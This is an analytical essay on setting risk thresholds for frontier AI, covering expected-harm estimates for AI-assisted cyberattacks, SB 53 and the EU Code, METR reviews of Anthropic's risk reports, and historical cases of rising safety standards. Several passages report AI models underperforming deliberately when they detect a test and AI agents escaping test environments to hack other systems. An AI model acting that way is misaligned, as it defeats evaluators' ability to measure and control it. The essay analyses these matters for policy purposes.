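Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Most companies' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which concern only what a model can do.

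"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk thresholds are better in principle because they concern the harm itself, but testers can measure a model's abilities far more reliably than anyone can estimate the resulting harm.

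Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of some terrible attack, and experts think 20 groups will attempt it each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most

0.0001 / 20 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million

No trial could measure such a small change directly. The experts would have to judge which abilities would cause it, and the company would test for those. If 200 groups were trying instead of 20, the allowance would be a tenth as large and the company would need a lower capability threshold.

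Setting the acceptable level beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable all along. The company could still produce an artificially low estimate. To make that harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different stages of an attack, so that none controls the final figure.

For dangers that existed before AI, they would generally limit the increase in risk, stated as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warned that if companies included the risk expected from competitors' models in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. They published this in June 2024, four months before Anthropic broadened its competitor clause.

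### The expected-harm method

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn companies' thresholds into common ones. For deliberate misuse, it uses the formula from the first section, multiplying attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success to get the expected harm from each type of attack. It then adds up the results and subtracts the harm that would happen without AI. Its example is an ordinary online service that gives the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

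| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of the extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords by phishing | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
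| Ransomware, smaller companies | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large companies | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four types of highly skilled attack | 3,272 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

In the first row, AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 1.92 million succeed at a cost of $10,000 each.

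Only two of these inputs rest directly on outside evidence. The 60% success rate comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The total harm without AI, $500 billion a year, comes from a study with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the remaining figures to illustrate the method, and adjusted the attempts, success rates and costs without AI so that the total harm came to $500 billion.

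They compare the result with $1 billion, a figure taken from California's definition of catastrophic risk. The result depends heavily on who can use the model.

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year | Range if the total without AI is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
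| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The differences between the rows come from the researchers' estimates of how well each restriction keeps criminals out. Their more useful result for auditors is that, to bring the harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 / 67.9). An auditor could then look for evidence that the company had met this target, such as how often fake customers pass identity checks.

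The comparison with California's figure is loose, because the law refers to a single incident and the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The total also leaves out AI's help to defenders. Even if that help cancelled out all the added harm in the first four rows, about $18 billion would remain. The total could also be too low, because it includes only the extra attacks that AI causes. If AI also raised the success rate of existing phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, the total would rise by another $16 billion.

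A bigger problem is that the total barely depends on the only ability anyone tested. By the researchers' calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm a year, because most of the estimate comes from assumptions about phishing and fraud. A $1 billion limit would rule out public access to that model too. The method makes clear what a company would have to prove, but it can't yet be used to tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones.

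### A floor that doesn't depend on the dollar figures

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed minimum standard on the test alone. Any model that can complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget would need stronger safeguards. They fix the budget because models do better with more computing, so a company could otherwise avoid the safeguards by testing its model with very little.

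They would require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt can't decide the matter. But with the method they name, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. To guard against a fluke, a regulator would have to require something stricter, such as two successes or a lower end above 5%.

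The events of April 2026 show why a common floor could help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated it High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so its score triggered no requirements. Anthropic was cautious anyway, and Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the company's costly safety decisions in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A common floor would have required both companies to act.

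That floor is already low for the newest models, since OpenAI has rated Astra as Critical. Anterola and colleagues propose higher steps for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended systems without human help. Regulators would have to keep adding such steps as models improved.

### Why biological risk has no figure

The same formula gives no usable number for biological weapons. Criminals attempt cyberattacks millions of times a year, so researchers can use records to correct bad estimates. Experts can also estimate the three quantities for sophisticated biological attacks, but these attacks are too rare to check any of the estimates against real events.

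Tests of AI models also cover only part of the problem. An attacker has to succeed at several stages, some of which depend on information and others on materials and practical skill. If an attacker already has an 80% chance of succeeding at planning, perfect help with that stage can raise the overall chance of success by only a quarter. Help with the hardest practical stages could matter much more, but there is little evidence about it.

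Anthropic's trials comparing people working with and without its models come closest to measuring the whole process. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues don't treat the figures as a trend, because the trials were small and a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test.

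If the evidence existed, the researchers would set a floor that applied when a model at least doubled the estimated chance of success, with the improvement concentrated in the hardest stages. Showing whether any model had reached that point would take a large, standardised study of expert opinion. The researchers also warn that the present obstacles may not last, because laboratory automation and specialised design software are making some of the practical stages easier.

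### A speed limit for automated AI research

Automated AI research does no direct harm that can be counted, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress. Their threshold is reached when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months.

They chose it because it fits what the three leading companies had already written. OpenAI's framework describes progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months", while Anthropic's policy in April 2026 described double the normal pace, measured over a year. If "several" means three, the two produce the same extra progress:

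(5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

(2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

The researchers tested Mythos Preview using a composite of many AI benchmarks. Anthropic's best score had risen 16 points in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year on the earlier trend. The new rate was 2.66 times the earlier one, well short of five times.

However, the rule would miss a slower acceleration that lasted longer. A company that progressed four times as fast as the old trend for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress without crossing the threshold. A limit on total extra progress would catch this case.

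The researchers insist that the trend must come from a fixed period, such as 2018 to 2024, because a moving baseline could conceal steady acceleration.

### What the law fixes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developers' control.

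The definition provides a unit of harm but no acceptable probability of that harm. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, and follow it. As Anterola and colleagues note, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for falling below a standard shared with other developers. A developer with a lenient framework can therefore comply easily.

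SB 53 does include one comparison with a world without AI. It excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Information available only from a competitor's chatbot is therefore not excluded.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to an absolute limit, because it banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor's amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

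The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs chooses its own risk levels, but it must define them in advance in measurable terms, base them at least partly on what its models can do, and explain which ones it accepts. It must also leave a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

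The Code also lets a company do less testing, and skip some outside evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as a similar "safe reference model". The company must know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and have no good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. This second condition resembles the French railway rule, which doesn't accept an unsatisfactory system as a baseline. In practice the reference will usually be one of the company's own models.

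| Rule | What it fixes | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The size of a catastrophe | The developer | Publish a policy and follow it |
| EU Code of Practice | The steps for judging risk | The developer, which must justify its choice to regulators | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Not yet settled | Voluntary commitments |

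Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that the six companies in the White House accord had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could, for example, require every company to log its agents' actions without setting a maximum level of risk. They will provide an absolute limit only if they also specify the result the controls must achieve.

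Congress is considering stronger rules. All three main bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to the comparison by Hashim and colleagues in early December.

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. That comes close to the limit on growth in risk that Krueger had not seen anyone propose.

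An approval system would give AI the independent checker it lacks, although the regulator would still have to choose the acceptable level of risk. The evidence the regulator needs before it can act also matters, because one that has to prove danger will stop fewer models than one that can wait for a company to prove safety. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Nathan Calvin objected that the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model.

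### How well can anyone measure the risk today?

The best public evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mostly uses words rather than numbers to state its main conclusions about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe, widespread misalignment it has failed to detect is "very unlikely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%, so readers can't tell from these words whether a model meets a limit of 1%.

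In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but more because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

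This was a fairly light review of a single document, and Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Even so, it suggests that "low" should not be treated as a stable measurement. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do harm, its developers need a new argument for the safety of the next model.

Anthropic has already had to revise some risk ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security implications, notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its misuse filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. An estimate can therefore be wrong because a safeguard isn't working, even if the reasoning about the model is sound.

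Measuring automated research has been no easier. METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was low. METR had far more access to private data for the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

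More data did not settle the question in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators explain that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Outsiders can't easily check the assessment, because the public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers.

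ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), published the same day, reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. Because the baseline is the previous year, this figure may not be directly comparable to the doubling in Anthropic's policy or to Anterola and colleagues' factor of five. If progress that year was already 1.5 times the older trend, the new pace is three times that trend. Whether a company has crossed a limit on speed can therefore depend as much on the baseline as on the measurement.

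### Are weak numbers worse than none?

A precise limit can mislead people if the estimates behind it are poor. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". In the cyber example, Anterola and colleagues estimated the chance of completing an attack on a large company's network in two ways, and got 60% from the simulated attack and 8.4% from multiplying the chances at each stage. A sevenfold difference like this would be enough to bring a company's $3 billion estimate of harm under a $1 billion limit.

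For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This approach relies less on doubtful estimates, but it also loses much of the appeal of an absolute limit, because the company may still go ahead.

Common floors and fixed baselines avoid part of the problem, because they don't require anyone to know the total risk. Suppose a test exaggerates every attacker's chance of success threefold. For people using the tools of 2023, the measured chance is 6% and the true chance is 2%. For people using a new model, the measured chance is 15% and the true chance is 5%. The new model multiplies the chance of success by 2.5, whether measured or true, so a rule that allowed no more than double the 2023 level would correctly exclude it. A competitor's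 careless release in 2026 wouldn't change the result, because the baseline would still be the 2023 level.

The error cancels only if it affects both measurements equally, which it won't if the new model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Tests also stop being informative once models score too highly, as happened with Anthropic's best tests for automated research. Regulators would then have to replace the test while keeping the limit the same, for example by running some older models through both tests. A 2023 baseline is also little use for loss of control, because there is no earlier risk to multiply.

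A common floor also avoids holding back only the careful developers, provided someone can enforce it. Anterola and colleagues think outsiders could already check parts of their cyber floor, but no existing body has the power to impose it on every company.

Their floors also start low. The threshold for automated research is the least demanding reading of what three companies had already written, so it began as a relative standard and would become absolute only once it was fixed. Fixing it would prevent a company from quietly weakening its threshold to match a rival's, but wouldn't show that the original threshold was strict enough. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to judge that, because the public bears the risk.

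## When do repeated failures raise standards?

Repeated failures seem to raise standards when outsiders can see them and when someone who can impose changes is either harmed by them or answers to the people who are. How often the failures happen seems to matter less. Airlines kept getting safer even as crashes became rare. Data breaches have been common for two decades, yet American law still mostly requires only "reasonable" security. The wave of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 has so far led to many warnings but few new requirements.

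Three older cases have measured outcomes.

| Repeated failure | Who paid for it | How visible it was | Who could impose a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Americans' personal data | Mostly banks and shops, and to a lesser extent the people whose data it was | Often hidden until laws made companies disclose it | State legislatures |
| Counterfeit cards in American shops | Banks, and later shops without chip terminals | Banks and card networks could count the losses | The card networks |
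| Fatal airline crashes | Passengers, crews and airlines | Public, with independent investigations | National aviation regulators |

### Breach-notification laws

A California law that took effect in 2003 was the first in the country to require companies to tell people when someone had taken their personal data. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had exposed records on about 163,000 people nationwide, at first told only the Californians. After an outcry it told the rest, and other states soon wanted the same protection. Eight more state laws took effect in 2005 and another 19 in 2006.

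These laws didn't require better security. Their supporters hoped that companies would spend more on it to avoid the cost and embarrassment of notifying customers, and that customers who received a notice would protect themselves.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, tested whether this worked. They couldn't simply count breaches, because a law that forces companies to disclose breaches makes the recorded number rise. They used reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not. An earlier draft by Romanosky and colleagues sets out the model, which is roughly

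log(thefts) = β × law + controls + state effect + period effect

The variable *law* is 1 when a state has a notification law in force and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the period effect removes changes that affected the whole country. With both removed, *β* is approximately the percentage change that came with the law.

The published estimate is that identity theft caused by breaches fell by 6.1%. The estimate in the draft was 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The security writer Bruce Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an analysis of data up to 2007 had found a fall of only about 2%.

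It isn't entirely clear what the 6.1% figure refers to. The draft measures all reported identity theft and attributes the whole effect to theft that began with a breach. If breaches caused 35% of identity theft, the highest share cited, a 6.1% fall in the total would mean a fall of about 17% in breach-related theft, the part the laws could affect (6.1 / 35).

The researchers found no sign that states with more identity theft passed laws sooner, and a sponsor of California's law attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought". Faster growth in theft may still have played a part, since theft rose more in the states that adopted laws in 2005 than in those that did so in 2006 or had none by the end of 2009. The laws' effect also may not have lasted, as it was clearest about a year after a law came into force and later estimates were not reliably different from zero. Stricter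 laws did no better than weaker ones. The researchers suggest that people may have stopped paying attention as notices piled up, but they didn't test this. Fewer than 10% of ChoicePoint's victims used the free credit monitoring it offered, compared with the 62% who told RAND they had accepted such an offer.

The cost of failure also fell largely on other companies. The average theft in 2005 was $6,383, and the victim lost $422 of that. Banks, card issuers and merchants, which were not necessarily the companies that had lost the data, absorbed most of the rest. In 2024, Hydari and colleagues still considered the laws' effectiveness "far from settled". Notification probably did some good, but its record is only modest evidence that making failures public is enough to raise standards.

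### Who pays for a counterfeit card

The American card networks changed who paid. Chip cards generate a new code for each purchase, so they are much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, but a chip is useless if the shop can't read it. Banks and shops each had a reason to wait for the other. From October 2015, the networks divided the cost of counterfeit cards used in shops like this:

| | The shop can read chips | The shop cannot |
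|---|---|---|
| The bank has issued a chip card | The bank pays | The shop pays |
| The bank has not | The bank pays | The bank pays |

A bank could therefore move its losses to any shop without a chip terminal by issuing chip cards, and the shop could move them back by installing one, without either having to wait for the other. The rule is relative, since what a shop owes depends on what the bank has done, but it gives both a reason to adopt the safer technology.

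Chip payments rose from under 5% of in-store card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards, according to Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed. The effect on fraud was much less impressive. For debit cards, she separates networks that traditionally use a PIN from those, such as Visa and Mastercard, that once used a signature.

| Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 spent in shops | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
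|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-based networks | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 |
| Signature-based networks | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 |

On the signature-based networks, counterfeit fraud was as high six years after the change as before it. This may be partly because cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals copied the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal read the stripe instead. Fraud with lost and stolen cards on these networks nearly tripled, and in 2018 the networks stopped requiring even a signature. In France and Australia, counterfeit fraud in 2021 was about 10 cents per $10,000.

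Mastercard had claimed much more. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016) reports a 54% drop in fraud costs for the year to April 2016. That figure covered only retailers that had finished or nearly finished installing chip terminals, so it would not show fraud that had moved to other retailers.

Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the change. They expected that share to fall as more merchants installed terminals, but by 2021 merchants were losing $7.90 per $10,000 on the signature-based networks, and banks $4.30. Cardholders' losses had risen to $2.50, for reasons Hayashi could not identify. A separate Kansas City Fed analysis found no significant rise in remote debit-card fraud right after the change, so criminals don't seem to have moved online in large numbers at first.

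The case shows how quickly a powerful private body can get companies to adopt a precaution. But the networks required a device rather than a limit on fraud, and the device is what companies adopted. The networks had announced the rule in 2011 and 2012, so it was not a response to the huge card thefts at Target in 2013 and Home Depot in 2014.

### Why airlines kept improving

Commercial aviation has by far the largest measured improvement. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that passengers worldwide faced about one death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 the rate was one per 13.7 million, about 97% lower.

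A plane crash is hard to hide, and pilots die in crashes along with their passengers. Under international rules, accident investigations exist to prevent future accidents and must not assign blame, which makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has been independent of the transport department since 1975. It can't order changes, but it publishes its findings, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to answer its recommendations. The FAA can ground every aircraft of a type. Congress can also require changes. In 1987, a year after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people, it ordered airlines to install equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft.

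Nobody can say how much of the 97% came from investigations. Engines, radar, weather forecasts and pilot training all improved over the same period, and there is no comparison group of similar countries without investigators. The 6% from the notification study is stronger evidence of cause and effect.

Regulators have tolerated known dangers even in aviation, the industry with the best safety record. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, an FAA analysis predicted about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft fly, and grounded it only after a second crash in March 2019. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the FAA's data recorded more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners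 there in a little over three years. The agency restricted the helicopter route within weeks of the collision, but the earlier near misses had not led it to do so.

Computer security has had nothing as durable as the crash investigators. In 2022 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled partly on them. The board concluded in 2024 that a serious break-in at Microsoft had been preventable. But it could not compel companies to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

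### The attacks of autumn 2026

The autumn of 2026 offers a chance to study a wave of failures while its outcome is still unknown. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that AI-assisted attacks have risen since September, but the centre published no count. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining software built for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

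Japan has the best official numbers because companies there must report serious breaches. The table comes from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), in which the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, summarises recent breaches involving unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
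| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The number of reports in the sixteen days in October was about two-thirds of the total for the whole previous financial year, which was 1,256 according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). There were probably fewer separate incidents than reports, because a company and its contractor may both report the same breach. One attack on a large supplier could therefore generate many reports. On 7 October the regulator also issued an alert about large leaks, which may have prompted some companies to check their systems and report what they found. But the count leaves out most financial and telecommunications companies. It also doesn't separate attacks that used AI from the rest, though *Double Trouble* (2026), an analysis by Nippon.com,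 says that many attacks used it.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on 5 December of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October, with targets including government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure around the world. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The FBI gives no total. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

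The head of Sygnia, which helps victims recover, told Satter that on 29 October it turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. Most of the 16 cyber-response, technology and insurance companies in Satter's survey reported dramatic increases that month, many of between 30% and 100%. These companies sell protection or recovery, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger, but turning customers away costs them money. Marsh's client reports also suggest an increase.

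The British centre's most important finding was that none of the weaknesses was new and that good practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that companies had tolerated such weaknesses "for far too long" and that attackers could now find them at scale. This long tolerance is close to a definition of ambient insecurity. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection may have been a reasonable risk when nobody was likely to find it for years, but not when an AI agent can find it in minutes. A company that judged its security by comparison with other companies would not have noticed that the risk had grown.

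A company in Japan that suffers a breach can now excuse itself by pointing out that Sony Life, Bandai Namco and All Nippon Airways reported possible leaks in the same week. The centre's finding undercuts that excuse because it compares companies with what they could have done, but it doesn't cover how much good practice would have cost them.

### Warnings and requirements

Most of the official response up to 5 December consists of advice, investigations and help for victims.

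| Response | What it obliges a company to do |
|---|---|
| Alert from Japan's privacy regulator, 7 October | Nothing new |
| Japan's emergency package, 6 November | Unclear until the government settles the details |
| British advice, 24 November | Nothing new |
| FBI recommendations, 5 December | Nothing new |
| US demands for documents and testimony from AI companies | Answer the questions |
| Planned EU investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | Cooperate, and possibly change a model or pay a fine |

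ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) reports that Japan's package includes AI and cyber rescue teams. CNA's *Japan launches emergency cybersecurity package after wave of attacks* (2026) also lists stronger investigation, support for victims and "security countermeasures". Only the countermeasures could become a new duty for companies.

The investigations of AI companies concern a different kind of failure. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer-protection law, in an inquiry that began in the summer and reportedly covers safety incidents. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's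 executives. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on the 4th that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers come from a law passed before these incidents, and some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the tests. An American investigation can end in an order for specific security measures, though neither has reached that stage. The audits promised in the White House accord are voluntary, and the main bills in Congress are not law.

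Even successful investigations would do little to stop the criminals, because nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded, or the attack software they run it with. Better security at the companies under attack would help more quickly, but no government has yet required it in response to the autumn's attacks.

The clearest new demand comes from other businesses. In *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says* (Hinton, 2026), Max Henderson, who leads incident response at the security company Kroll, says that customers and partners now often want a letter confirming that a breached company is safe before they resume work with it. Waiting for that letter has become a leading cause of lost business among Kroll's clients. A company that earns 85% of its revenue from two partners could fail if both refused to come back. Most shoppers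 stay after a breach, but a business partner whose own systems are at risk has more reason to leave and more power to insist on confirmation. However, partners make this demand only after a breach, and Kroll is paid to help companies meet it.

It is too early to interpret the lack of new rules as acceptance. The state notification bills took a median of about nine months to go from introduction to taking effect, and the card networks gave shops at least three years' notice.

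### What decides between tightening and acceptance

Three conditions seem to matter. Someone with authority has to see the failures, they have to suffer from them or answer to those who do, and there has to be a known remedy. The card networks met all three conditions. Cyber insurers also met them when they tightened their terms between 2020 and 2022, but they cut prices again once profits recovered, so a standard raised this way may last only as long as the losses.

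Before Challenger, NASA's managers could see the damaged seals and had the power to stop launches, but delays caused them serious problems and they faced no consequences as long as flights succeeded. The FAA was in a similar position with the helicopters near Washington. Both agencies acted after people had died. Familiarity with the danger may also have dulled their judgement, but even without it they had little incentive to act.

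If the British centre is right, the remedy exists in autumn 2026. The other two conditions are only partly met. Japan publishes counts of its breaches, while Britain and the United States have released mainly descriptions. Victims and their insurers bear much of the cost, far more than the suppliers of weak software and of the models used in attacks. Insurers and large customers will therefore probably tighten their requirements before governments do.

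That prediction rests on about half a dozen cases, most of them American and all familiar because something notable happened. Three conditions that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, too many for these cases to show which condition matters most or whether all three are necessary. The cases fit a simpler explanation nearly as well, that governments act when people die and leave companies to sort out most other losses among themselves. A better test would start with a large set of repeated failures, chosen without knowing what followed, and count how many led to a stricter rule.
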